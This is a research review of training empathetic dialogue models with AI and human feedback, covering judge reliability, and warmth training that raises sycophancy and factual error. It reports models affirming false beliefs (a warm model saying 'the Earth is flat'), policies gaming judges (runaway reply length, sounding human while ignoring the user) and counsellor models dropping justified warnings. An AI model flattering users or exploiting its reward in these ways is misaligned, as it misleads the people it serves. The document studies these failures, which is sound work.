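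A larger sample of ordinary conversations would do little to expose the problem, because the harmful replies are rare until training makes them common. People need to rate the trained policy's own replies, especially those the judge scored highest. The PsyCoPref study is a partial example. Therapists agreed with GPT-4o on 88.5% of the labelled pairs, but on 82.5% when comparing the trained model's replies with GPT-4o's own. The drop could mean that the model had learned to exploit some of the judge's errors. But the labelled pairs had already passed a filter that removed close calls, so the later comparison was probably harder regardless. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to select pairs in the same way before and after training.

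## Does an AI judge of empathy need human ratings to learn from?

If a policy learns to exploit whatever its judge overrates, one remedy is to train the judge on human ratings. Small models seem to need this training badly, but a large model with a long, careful prompt can work without it. In one test, such a model performed far better on unfamiliar replies than a judge trained for the task. No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train one copy of a dialogue model on human empathy labels and another on AI labels, then have a different group of people compare the two.

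### The people behind an AI label

A developer who wants an AI judge can prompt a general-purpose model, fine-tune a model on human ratings, or have a model label the response pairs and ask people to check the labels. Prompting is the quickest to set up, but every verdict requires a call to a large model, which the provider may change at any time. Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of ratings but produces a judge that is cheap to run and stays the same. Checking should take less work than rating from scratch, though a person who sees the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

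These methods usually draw on human data somewhere. Experts scored the examples in the prompt that Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini, helped write PsyCoPref's principles, and annotated the errors that Zhang and colleagues used for the filter in *DecoupledESC*. *An Empathetic User-Centric Chatbot for Emotional Support* (2023) describes an early, simple case in which three annotators took part in the rating. The developers trained a reward model on 9,742 of the resulting pairs, kept 1,000 for testing, and used the model to label the unannotated data.

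Human labels are also the only way to find out how a judge is wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers both human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs, and defines bias as any difference between the probability that people prefer a reply and the probability that the AI judge does. Collecting more AI labels improves the estimate of the judge's preferences but adds no information about people's.

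*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) used human annotators to check existing preference labels. The labelled pairs of replies came from a tree search over possible conversations, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used. Two annotators ranked 160 emotional-support pairs, favouring replies that encouraged the user to express their feelings freely. Fleiss's kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.67 across the two annotators and the search. Because this figure pools all three, strong agreement between the annotators could hide weaker agreement with the search.

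When the annotators' label differed from the search's, it was often a tie. The team suggests this is because the search looked ahead in the conversation and the annotators couldn't. That may be right, but annotators would also report a tie if the difference the search found didn't matter.

### Learning from 1,600 rated conversations

*Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression* (Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case for fine-tuning a judge on human ratings. The team used an existing set of 1,600 conversations between people and a Japanese chatbot, each 32 turns long. Annotators had rated every conversation from 0 to 10 on 12 statements, such as whether the chatbot was consistent, seemed to have feelings, or was worth talking to again. The team added an output layer that produces a number to a language model and trained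 the model to predict these ratings.

They kept a tenth of the conversations for testing and measured Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items. The table shows four of the 12 measures.

| Measure | Untuned model, prompted | GPT-3.5, prompted | Fine-tuned 1.8B | Fine-tuned 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Attentiveness | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
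| Humanness | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Trust | None | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The untuned model gave every conversation the same score for trust, so there was no correlation to compute. Fine-tuning made a large difference, but only in the 7B model. The 1.8B model learned from the same ratings and did barely better than GPT-3.5 on empathy, so the ratings weren't enough by themselves. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, so its 0.41 is a poor guide to how well a newer model would do with a good prompt. The 0.85 also has limits, because it comes from about 160 conversations, all with the same chatbot, and Yoshida and colleagues give no figure for how well two people agree.

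The name of the "Empathetic" measure is also misleading. In English, its statement reads "I was able to empathize with the system's utterances," so it measures whether the person could feel for the chatbot, not whether the chatbot understood the person. If the woman who failed her driving test talked to a chatbot that complained about its own bad week, she could truthfully give it a 9. Attentiveness, which measures whether the system seemed interested in the user, is closer to perceived empathy. The 7B judge did equally well on that measure, so the case for fine-tuning still holds.

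Yoshida and colleagues then used the 7B judge to train two Japanese chat models, calm and youri, on short conversations from a Japanese counterpart of EmpatheticDialogues. They trained each model separately for each of the 12 measures, once with PPO and once with DPO on pairs of its own replies that the judge had scored. One person ranked replies from the untrained, PPO and DPO versions on 100 items per measure, and also rated how natural they were. These are the results of training for the "Empathetic" measure:

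| Model | Judge's score (0–10) | Human rank (1 is best, 3 worst) | Human rating of naturalness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm, untrained | 4.77 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| calm, PPO | 4.80 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| calm, DPO | 5.17 | 1.44 | 3.14 |
| youri, untrained | 4.82 | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| youri, PPO | 4.85 | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| youri, DPO | 5.13 | 1.63 | 1.97 |

DPO did best on all three counts. PPO barely raised the score, and it made youri's replies less natural on 10 of the 12 measures. However, the comparison is uneven because DPO ran for 120 passes through its data and PPO for two. The DPO replies also weren't good in absolute terms, since a 3 on the naturalness scale means "somewhat undesirable."

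The judge's scores and the human rankings did not agree very closely. On calm, DPO raised the score for "Empathetic" less than for any other measure. Yet the rater ranked the DPO reply level with or above the untrained model's more often on this measure than on any other, in 84% of cases. That figure includes ties, so a model that hadn't changed would have got 100%. The rater's opinions are useful evidence because they weren't used in the reward, but they come from only one person.

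The judge also gave high scores to dull replies, such as "Yes" or "I think it's good", as long as they sounded natural. Yoshida and colleagues trace this to the human raters, who implicitly considered how natural a conversation was even when asked about something else. A judge trained on such ratings learns the same bias. Another likely cause is that the judge was trained on 32-turn conversations with one chatbot but then scored other models' replies in four-turn conversations, a task on which its correlation of 0.85 was never measured.

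### Echo-N1: asking a model what the user would want

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite concern, that outside annotators are the wrong people to ask. A reply that seems natural to an expressive user may feel intrusive to a guarded one, and they argue that annotators grading it will drift towards their own tastes. They also distrust users' descriptions of themselves, because someone who claims to like enthusiasm may want calm, practical help under stress. The team works at NatureSelect, a start-up that builds AI companions, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its training works.

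Their pipeline begins with conversations from human annotators and keeps those that call for empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro then infers the user's personality, situation, likes and sensitivities. It also writes guidelines for a good reply and five replies, graded from 1 to 5 with reasons. The conversation's original annotator verifies all of this.

Gemini next rewrites weaker replies into a "golden" version. Each pair uses the golden version as the chosen reply and a lower-graded reply as the rejected one. The team stopped Gemini from rewriting replies graded 4 or 5 because it tended to overwork them until they deserved only a 3.

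Zhang and colleagues used these pairs to train judges that write a user profile and an analysis before choosing a reply. They tested the judges on similar pairs and on pairs of replies from a different model, Kimi K2.

| Judge | Correct on familiar data | Correct on Kimi K2's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 8B | 83.2% | 53.5% |
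| Echo-N1 judge, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| WorldPM 72B, fine-tuned on the same pairs | 98.0% | 78.3% |

WorldPM scores each reply separately, so random guessing would be right half the time. The other judges had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders, so guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. The judge that scored 69.0% therefore did better than a direct comparison with WorldPM suggests, but it still scored 24 points lower than on familiar data, whereas prompted Gemini had no such drop.

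The team nevertheless concludes that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of empathy, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 92.0%. Their better argument is that using Gemini to judge every reply in reinforcement learning would be slow and expensive. It needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, which the team had designed with psychologists, and its performance collapsed when they shortened it. The 92.0% may also overstate Gemini's accuracy. Gemini had graded the replies in the training data, and if it also helped label the Kimi K2 pairs, the score partly measures its agreement with itself.

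The case for training a judge is stronger for another quality the team wanted, sounding human. Here the label is whether a person or a model wrote the text. Prompted versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 42%, 44% and 51% of the time, which is about the level of chance. The team's own judges reached about 90%.

When a prompted model was used as the reward for sounding human, the reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply was a rant against secular morality that called the user a hero and a light and trailed off into "you, you, you." Gemini labelled it human with 95 out of 100 confidence, treating the repetition as a sign of overflowing emotion.

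High test accuracy didn't make a judge safe to use as a reward for training either. WorldPM did best on the familiar pairs, but when it supplied the reward, the policy's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The chosen replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to reward length itself. Comparing each reply with a fixed reference answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the continuous score with a better-or-worse verdict also delayed it.

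This runaway growth did not occur with the judge that wrote out its reasoning, but that run also rewarded the policy for sounding human, which may have discouraged long speeches. Among the judges of human-sounding text, the version that saw only the reply caught 91% of a set of deceptive examples, but it was unusable in training because the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring what the user had said. The version that also saw the conversation caught only 31% of those examples but worked better as a reward.

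In *Echo-N1*, training raised the policy's overall score on the team's own tests from 29.7 to 73.5, compared with 90.8 for Gemini. But Gemini also wrote the graded replies, supplied the reference answers for training and was the main judge of the results, with three other models helping to judge part of the score. The paper reports no human ratings of the finished model, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects greater empathy rather than a closer match to the kind of reply Gemini scores highly.

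### Whose preferences are these?

The worry that annotators project their own preferences is well founded. In the conversations Kumar and colleagues studied, experts' ratings barely matched those of the people who had received the support. But a model's inference about a user is also a projection, usually from the same text and with no better access to what the person feels.

*Echo-N1* includes an example of its judge's reasoning. A student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam writes that all the memorization is making them break down. One candidate reply sympathizes and asks whether they are still memorizing. The other says "my head hurts just hearing about it" and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge concludes that the student wants the pain of memorizing recognized, not solved, and gives the second reply 5 points, a grade its instructions describe as almost impossible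 to achieve.

The judge is given only one sentence and a personality type, so it fills in what such a person would typically want, using patterns in its training data and the team's principles of empathy. Another student might welcome the question and find the mention of a headache insincere, because a chatbot can't have one. A human annotator would also fill in the gap, but annotators' different tastes partly cancel out over many labels, whereas a single model applies the same assumptions to everybody.

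Applying a person's preferences seems to be much easier for a model than guessing them. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which isn't about empathy, a Qwen2.5 32B judge and human raters worked from the same written criteria for what a particular person wanted. They favoured the same reply in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. An empathy judge rarely receives such criteria, so it has to come up with its own.

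*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that model judges match human ratings less closely on open-ended questions where people disagree. Some of this drop in agreement is unavoidable, since an average rating means less when opinions are divided. But a judge that understood individual users would be most valuable in these cases.

The verification step in *Echo-N1* could partly answer the objection. If the annotator who checked Gemini's work wrote the user's side of the conversation, the label comes close to measuring perceived empathy. The paper doesn't specify which side the annotator wrote, or how often annotators overruled Gemini. If they almost never did, Gemini might be very good at inferring how people feel, or the annotators might have approved whatever looked reasonable. Their approval is also a human judgement, so the pipeline still depends on the source of bias the team set out to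 avoid.

The case for asking people is stronger when they are the users themselves than when they are strangers reading a transcript. A model's guess has the advantage of being written down, so a developer could show it to users and find out how often it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues didn't report such a test.

### No direct comparison of human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues trained matching policies for summaries and general dialogue, one set on human labels and the other on AI labels, but no published study appears to have done this for empathy. The closest experiments change something else besides the source of the labels.

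*From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) compares preference pairs in which the chosen reply was human-annotated, written by GPT-4, or refined from the model's own answer. The rejected reply was always the model's first attempt. All three kinds of pairs improved emotional support. The refined replies helped less at first but continued to help over later rounds because the model could produce new ones. The comparison can't show whether a person or a model chooses better between the same two replies, because the replies themselves differed.

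In *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, a second round of DPO with additional human preferences brought modest improvements over the first, but a second round with more AI labels might have done the same.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its method, CARE, has a model write a new scoring rubric for each turn of a conversation. The rubric divides its weight among cognitive empathy, affective empathy and "proactive" empathy, which means strengthening the person's ability to move forward. A second model uses the rubric to score the policy's replies.

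The rubric writer first learned from 1,500 rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had produced from existing support conversations. It then trained on about 2,800 pairs of model-written replies, with three human judgements per pair and the majority deciding. In this second stage, a rubric earned a reward for scoring the reply people preferred above the other one:

$$r_{\text{pref}} = \sum_{d} w_d\,\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(\frac{s^{+}_{d,i}-s^{-}_{d,i}}{\tau}\right)$$

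Here w_d is the weight on one kind of empathy, d, and C_d is its set of criteria. The scores of the preferred and rejected replies on criterion i are s⁺ and s⁻. The tanh function limits the influence of very large score gaps, and τ, set to 0.7, controls how soon it does so.

Suppose people prefer Reply A to Reply B for the woman with the driving test. The rubric has one criterion for each kind of empathy, and A scores a point higher than B on affective empathy, a point lower on proactive empathy, and the same on cognitive empathy. A rubric with weights of 0.5 for affective and 0.2 for proactive empathy receives a reward of 0.27, while one with those weights swapped receives −0.27. The rubric writer learns from people's choices to give affective empathy more weight at this point in the conversation. Before the second stage, its rubrics gave cognitive empathy the most weight throughout. Afterward,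 they typically gave affective empathy the most weight early on and cognitive empathy the most from about the eighth turn.

The second stage had a fairly small effect on agreement with people. On 166 held-out pairs, rubrics from the first stage favoured the human choice 47.6% of the time, tied 24.1% and favoured the other reply 28.3%. After the second stage, agreement rose to 59.4% and ties fell to 11.5%, but the share of wrong choices barely changed, at 29.1%. With ties left out, accuracy rose only from about 63% to 67%.

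On SentientBench, which uses the same kind of simulated user as RLVER, a policy trained with the first-stage rubrics scored 28.2 out of 100, and one trained with the final rubrics scored 91.4. Having fewer ties may explain part of the difference, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies with equal scores. The choice of judge may also explain some of it, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged this comparison and a smaller model from the same family had supplied the reward.

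In a blind comparison, fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology preferred the finished CARE model's replies to those of RLVER and MICA, another reinforcement-learning method. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. They didn't see replies from the policy trained with first-stage rubrics, so the result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the human labels contributed.

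Huang and colleagues also did not test a version in which a model labelled the same 2,800 pairs. Adding a preference stage to their method raised results with simulated users from 28.2 to 91.4, but we don't know how much of that gain AI labels would have produced.

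## Does training for empathy weaken honesty and accuracy?

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more willing to agree with false beliefs, but researchers disagree about how much of this harm comes from the warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, attribute it to the warmth itself. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the same kind of conversations, with no warmth added, did about as much harm. Both teams mainly trained models to imitate example replies, so the direct evidence on AI feedback comes from two smaller experiments. In both, the models got worse at something other than empathy.

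Training for empathy is suspected of weakening honesty and accuracy by rewarding replies that go along with a user's mistakes. Suppose the woman who failed her driving test writes, "That's three fails, so now I'm banned from retaking it for a year." There is no such rule. One reply says that a year's wait on top of everything else must feel crushing. Another expresses sympathy and tells her she can book a new test. A judge asked which reply makes her feel more understood might well pick the first, because it agrees with everything she said. The preference pair doesn't record that the chosen reply confirmed a mistake, so a policy trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to treat agreement as part of empathy.

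The same thing could happen without any reward. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore expected that training a model to use warm language would also bring out the accommodating behaviour that tends to go with it.

### Warm rewrites and wrong answers

To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

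The study used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies written by a model, and no human or AI compared one reply with another. It therefore shows what learning a warm style can do to a model, but is only indirect evidence about training on AI preferences.

The team used a GPT-2 warmth score to check that the models had become warmer. Shi and colleagues later found that this score favours short texts, and the warm models did write shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877). This would be a concern if the score were the only evidence, but human raters also found the replies warmer.

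The models then answered questions with known answers: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions rephrased as a user might ask them (MedQA), and prompts that invite conspiracy theories (the disinformation part of the MASK test). GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team validated its marking against human annotations of 470 outputs. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on MASK, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA.

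In some versions, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any expressed emotion | 8.9 |
| Expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

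The estimates come from several regressions, and in the one for false beliefs the gap on plain questions is 6.8 points instead of 7.4. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are well above these averages and presumably describe particular models and conditions.

Sadness made the largest difference of any single cue, while anger and happiness had no clear effect. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry and adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!" Agreeing with the user doesn't explain every error. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the user asks whether the Moon landings were real without offering an opinion, and the warm model replies that there are "lots of differing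 opinions out there".

Several checks support the team's explanation. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and a multiple-choice knowledge test, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models' and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), ran this check on only two models, and the published version added GPT-4o. The GPT-4o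 comparison is less clean than the other two because the cold version needed a lower learning rate than the warm one, and a lower rate generally changes a model less.

### Was it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

Training a control model on cold replies could hide damage from the fine-tuning itself, because concise, direct replies may make the model more accurate. Fine-tuning on the original replies would be a better comparison.

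Shi and colleagues made that comparison with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They trained one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies ("no tone") and another on warm rewrites of those replies, produced with the warmth instructions from Ibrahim's study. The last column gives GPT-4o's empathy ratings for the models' answers to counselling questions.

| Model | Training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MASK honesty | MedQA | Empathy (1–5) |
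|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66% | 74% | 50% | 59% | 3.47 |
| | No tone | 64% | 65% | 34% | 57% | 3.25 |
| | Warm | 60% | 65% | 42% | 56% | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 54% | 82% | 31% | 66% | 3.95 |
| | No tone | 49% | 73% | 63% | 63% | 3.04 |
| | Warm | 45% | 76% | 65% | 62% | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | None | 49% | 73% | 68% | 68% | 3.55 |
| | No tone | 35% | 70% | 42% | 58% | 3.19 |
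| | Warm | 44% | 71% | 57% | 59% | 4.49 |

The warm model did worse than the no-tone model in only four of 12 comparisons on the four factual and honesty tests, by at most 4 points. On DeepSeek, it did better on all four tests. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift: while training on long, wandering chats, the models lost some of their skill at answering short factual questions like those in the tests.

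Given this result, if a warm model scores 9 points below the original, we can't simply attribute the drop to warmth, because training on neutral replies might have lowered the score just as much.

I don't think Shi's result refutes Ibrahim's finding. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, Shi's models picked from listed options, while Ibrahim's wrote free answers. Ibrahim's warm models also held up on a multiple-choice test, so warmth may do harm mainly in open conversation. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for Ibrahim's open models, and only on models of 8 billion parameters. These differences would tend to produce more forgetting, whatever the tone. Shi's neutral replies were ChatGPT's originals, while the warm ones had been rewritten, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as tone.

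The control also provides almost no evidence about sycophancy. In Shi's test, the user states a view on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks for the model's opinion. Before any fine-tuning, the three models sided with the user about 94–96% of the time, which left little room for them to get worse. Ibrahim found some of the largest effects when users expressed false beliefs, which Shi's test doesn't include.

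Distribution shift alone doesn't easily explain the results of Shi's prompting experiments, because prompting changes no weights. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since the test requires an exact match and can mark a correct but chatty answer wrong. But Llama 3.1 8B also fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA, which is multiple-choice, and from 43% to 22% in medical reasoning. GPT-4o-mini did, however, become much more honest on MASK, and Llama's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the long prompt gave it some structure to follow.

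Fine-tuning on the wrong kind of conversation seems to damage small models. Warmth itself also seems able to cause harm, to a degree that depends on the model and the task.

### Training on PERM's reward

Shi and colleagues also ran the most direct test of AI feedback. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on PERM's reward, using PERM's released code and 3,000 of its prompts. They replaced the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a smaller model, GLM-4 9B. They kept the reward's bystander penalty, which is supposed to discourage inaccurate replies.

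| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (1–5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| TriviaQA | 35% | 29% |
| MASK honesty | 26% | 20% |
| Answers that don't side with the user | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 77% |
| MedQA | 61% | 63% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 87% |

GLM-4 supplied the reward, while GPT-4o rated the counselling replies. TriviaQA has an answer key, so its result doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

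This was one model and one training run, and the changes are small. MASK has 125 questions here, so a 6-point drop is seven or eight answers. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points either way. The 6-point drop on TriviaQA, with 500 questions, is about as large as its margin of error. (Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.)

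The rerun also lacks the control that the same team found missing in Ibrahim's study. A second policy, trained on the same prompts with a reward unrelated to empathy, might have lost just as much factual recall. PERM taught the policy to write an analysis and then a reply to an emotional message, which is a very different task from answering trivia. The bystander penalty evidently didn't prevent the losses. The result fits the suspected mechanism but doesn't show that rewarding empathy caused the losses.

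### Counsellors that stop raising the problem

Honesty can also suffer when a model leaves something out. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues for carrying on as before, the counsellor should "roll with resistance", which means accepting what the client feels without dropping the subject. The counsellor can get this wrong by agreeing that there is no problem or by confronting the client with warnings and instructions.

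In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested the effect of preference training that penalises only capitulation or only confrontation. They took 452 moments of resistance from a public set of counselling transcripts and gathered good and bad replies to each. An AI judge scored every reply from 0 to 3 on goal persistence (whether it keeps the possible change in view) and on attunement (whether it reflects the client's position and respects their freedom to choose). The team then built DPO datasets from the same pool of good replies. The rejected replies were capitulations in one dataset, confrontations in another and a mix of both in a third.

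Three separate model families wrote the scripted bad replies, labelled the training data and judged the results. For 142 new moments, the final judge compared each trained model's reply with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Wins on goal persistence | Wins on attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to roll with resistance, no training | 45% | 81% |
| SFT on the good replies | 35% | 52% |
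| DPO, capitulation rejected | 52% | 53% |
| DPO, both rejected | 42% | 58% |
| DPO, confrontation rejected | 40% | 61% |

Rejecting confrontation made the model more attuned and less persistent. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also became less persistent, with win rates of 39% and 38%, but attunement rose only slightly on Llama and not at all on Qwen2.5.

The likely reason is that the rejected replies include confronting ones, which are pushy but also keep the conversation on drinking. DPO lowers the probability of the whole reply, so the model learns to avoid both. In one example, a client says they don't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over an evening. The original model answers that this can still be binge drinking and asks how they feel about that. The trained model replies "That's a good point" and says that what matters is how the drinking happens, not the total. A user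 would probably find the second reply more pleasant, but it leaves out a justified warning.

Training the models to reject capitulating replies had very little effect, because they rarely capitulate. In sampled replies, Qwen3 confronted the client 35% of the time and capitulated 8.5% of the time. Training on scripted failures alone didn't change the models' behaviour, since they already avoided replies like those. For the other two models, the capitulation sets contained only 20 and 47 pairs, too few to draw strong conclusions.

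The results also depended on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced the win rate for persistence from 40% to 26% and raised the win rate for attunement from 61% to 73%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that preference training, not attunement, reduced persistence, since a prompt alone achieved more attunement with a smaller drop. The comparison of DPO versions supports this conclusion because the versions differed only in the kind of rejected reply used in training. But training a model to imitate the good replies, with no rejected replies, lowered persistence to 35%, so the good replies may account for some of the drop. The gap between the prompted model's 45% and the DPO model's 40% is also within the margin of error.

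Human evaluation of the results was limited. Three coders with counselling training compared 50 pairs, and their majority verdict matched an AI judge's in 76% of decided cases on persistence and 71% on attunement. When they scored single replies for persistence, they barely agreed with one another (average weighted kappa 0.13), partly because one of them gave high marks for pushiness.

### Human feedback rewards agreement too

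None of this shows that human labels would be safer. *Constitutional AI* used AI feedback partly because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and crowdworkers can reward agreement too. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), a critique of RLHF, argues without testing the claim experimentally that demanding helpfulness can lead to sycophancy, because a reply seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. Chen and colleagues cite experimental work by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which RLHF taught a model to persuade evaluators that its answers were correct without making them correct.

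In the best-known case outside the laboratory, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 over concerns about sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as a sign that changing a chatbot's personality can cause sycophancy in products people already use. The release had no control group, so we can't tell how large the effect was or whether AI labels would have done better or worse.

The missing comparison of human and AI labels of empathy would also need to include a count of how often the model trained on each confirms a false belief. In the driving-test example, a crowdworker who doesn't know the rules on retakes could make the same mistake as the AI judge. The woman herself might be more likely than either to make it, because she already believes she is banned.

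### Joint rewards and matched tone

Both teams suggest rewarding warmth and correctness together, but neither has tried it. PERM's bystander score is a weak version of this, since its judge grades accuracy without a reference answer. EmoLLM's reward for factual reliability came closer, but its gain in medical accuracy still needs to be tested on outside questions. A joint reward also works only where someone knows the right answer. It could penalize a false claim about retaking a driving test, but not one about what the woman's brother meant by his jokes.

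Ibrahim and colleagues also propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. This too is untested.

There is more evidence for matching the tone to the situation. Shi and colleagues first tried this with prompts. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to put accuracy first and warmth second raised its honesty on MASK from 50% to 85%, but the model still sided with the user on 77% of opinion questions, down from 96%. A prompt that allowed warmth only for emotional topics protected GPT-4o-mini's factual scores. However, the model followed it too strictly and became less empathetic even in counselling, where its rating fell from 3.67 to 3.35.

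The team then fine-tuned models on 4,803 examples similar to the test questions. GPT-4o answered every prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone chosen by subject: direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. These are the results for honesty on MASK:

| Model | Before | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
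| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Training on consistently warm replies lowered honesty in all three models, and training on replies with matched tone did better in each. GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies to the same prompts, so this comparison isolates tone better than the ShareGPT one. The result is evidence against the paper's claim that warmth isn't the root cause. However, the firm replies may explain part of the difference, because they specifically taught the models to disagree.

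Losses on most other tests were much smaller than after the ShareGPT training, partly because several of the training sets came from the same sources as the tests. After training with matched tone, Llama's score for writing code fell from 43% to 32%, and it still agreed with the user on about 90% of opinion questions. Across three models and six automatic measures of empathy, the version trained on warm replies throughout scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons.

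Shi and colleagues also asked Llama and DeepSeek factual questions with one emotional sentence added. Without fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, sometimes because it referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. After either kind of fine-tuning on the 4,803 examples, its accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Adding emotional sentences made all the models more honest on MASK. On TriviaQA, it reduced the warm models' accuracy by about as much as the untrained models', or less. This doesn't match Ibrahim's finding that emotion widens the gap between warm and untrained models, but Shi's questions contained no false beliefs for the models to agree with.

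For preference training, Chen and colleagues recommend penalizing capitulation and confrontation together. Their even mixture of the two gave win rates of 42% for persistence and 58% for attunement, a compromise that doesn't remove the trade-off. More examples of capitulation might help, but models that seldom capitulate produce few examples until training has already made them more likely to capitulate.

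## Do repeated rounds of training amplify a model's own value judgements?

Repeated training can turn a slight preference in an AI judge into a strong tendency in the model it trains. The effect depends largely on whether each round penalizes distance from the original model or only from the previous round's model. In experiments that fit this account, several personality traits grew when each round of preference training built on the last, and mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. None of the empathy studies above tracked a model's value judgements across rounds, so the size of the effect on comfort, advice or agreement is unknown.

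### What an empathy label decides

Some judging errors are factual, such as confirming a nonexistent ban on driving-test retakes, but other choices have no correct answer to check against. Suppose the woman who failed her test writes that she is giving up on driving and won't see her brother for a while. One reply tells her both decisions make sense after the week she has had. Another sympathizes, then asks whether she might feel differently about her brother next month. A third suggests telling him that the jokes hurt, and trying a new instructor.

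Any judge that labels these replies takes a position on what is good for her. Picking the first reply puts comfort ahead of challenge and validation ahead of advice. It also applies a cultural norm, since families differ on whether a few weeks of silence is a healthy boundary or a serious breach of duty. People would also disagree about whether it is kind or intrusive for a chatbot to name her shame.

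Value amplification is the growth of a leaning in a model's value judgements over rounds of training. Where the leaning can grow depends on whether the judge changes between rounds. PERM used a fixed outside judge, GPT-4o-mini with one set of rubrics, so a leaning could grow in the policy but not in the judge. Some developers retrain the judge between rounds on the newest policy's replies, and others have the policy label its own replies. In the latter case, every update to the policy also changes the judge, unless the developer keeps a frozen copy for labelling.

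### How a slight preference compounds

The training methods described earlier aim for a high average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model. Sort the policy's replies to a message into those that validate the person's decision and those that challenge it, and suppose the judge scores every validating reply higher by the same gap, Δ. If the reference model validates with probability q and the trained policy with probability p, the objective is, apart from a constant,

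$$J(p) = p\,\Delta - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

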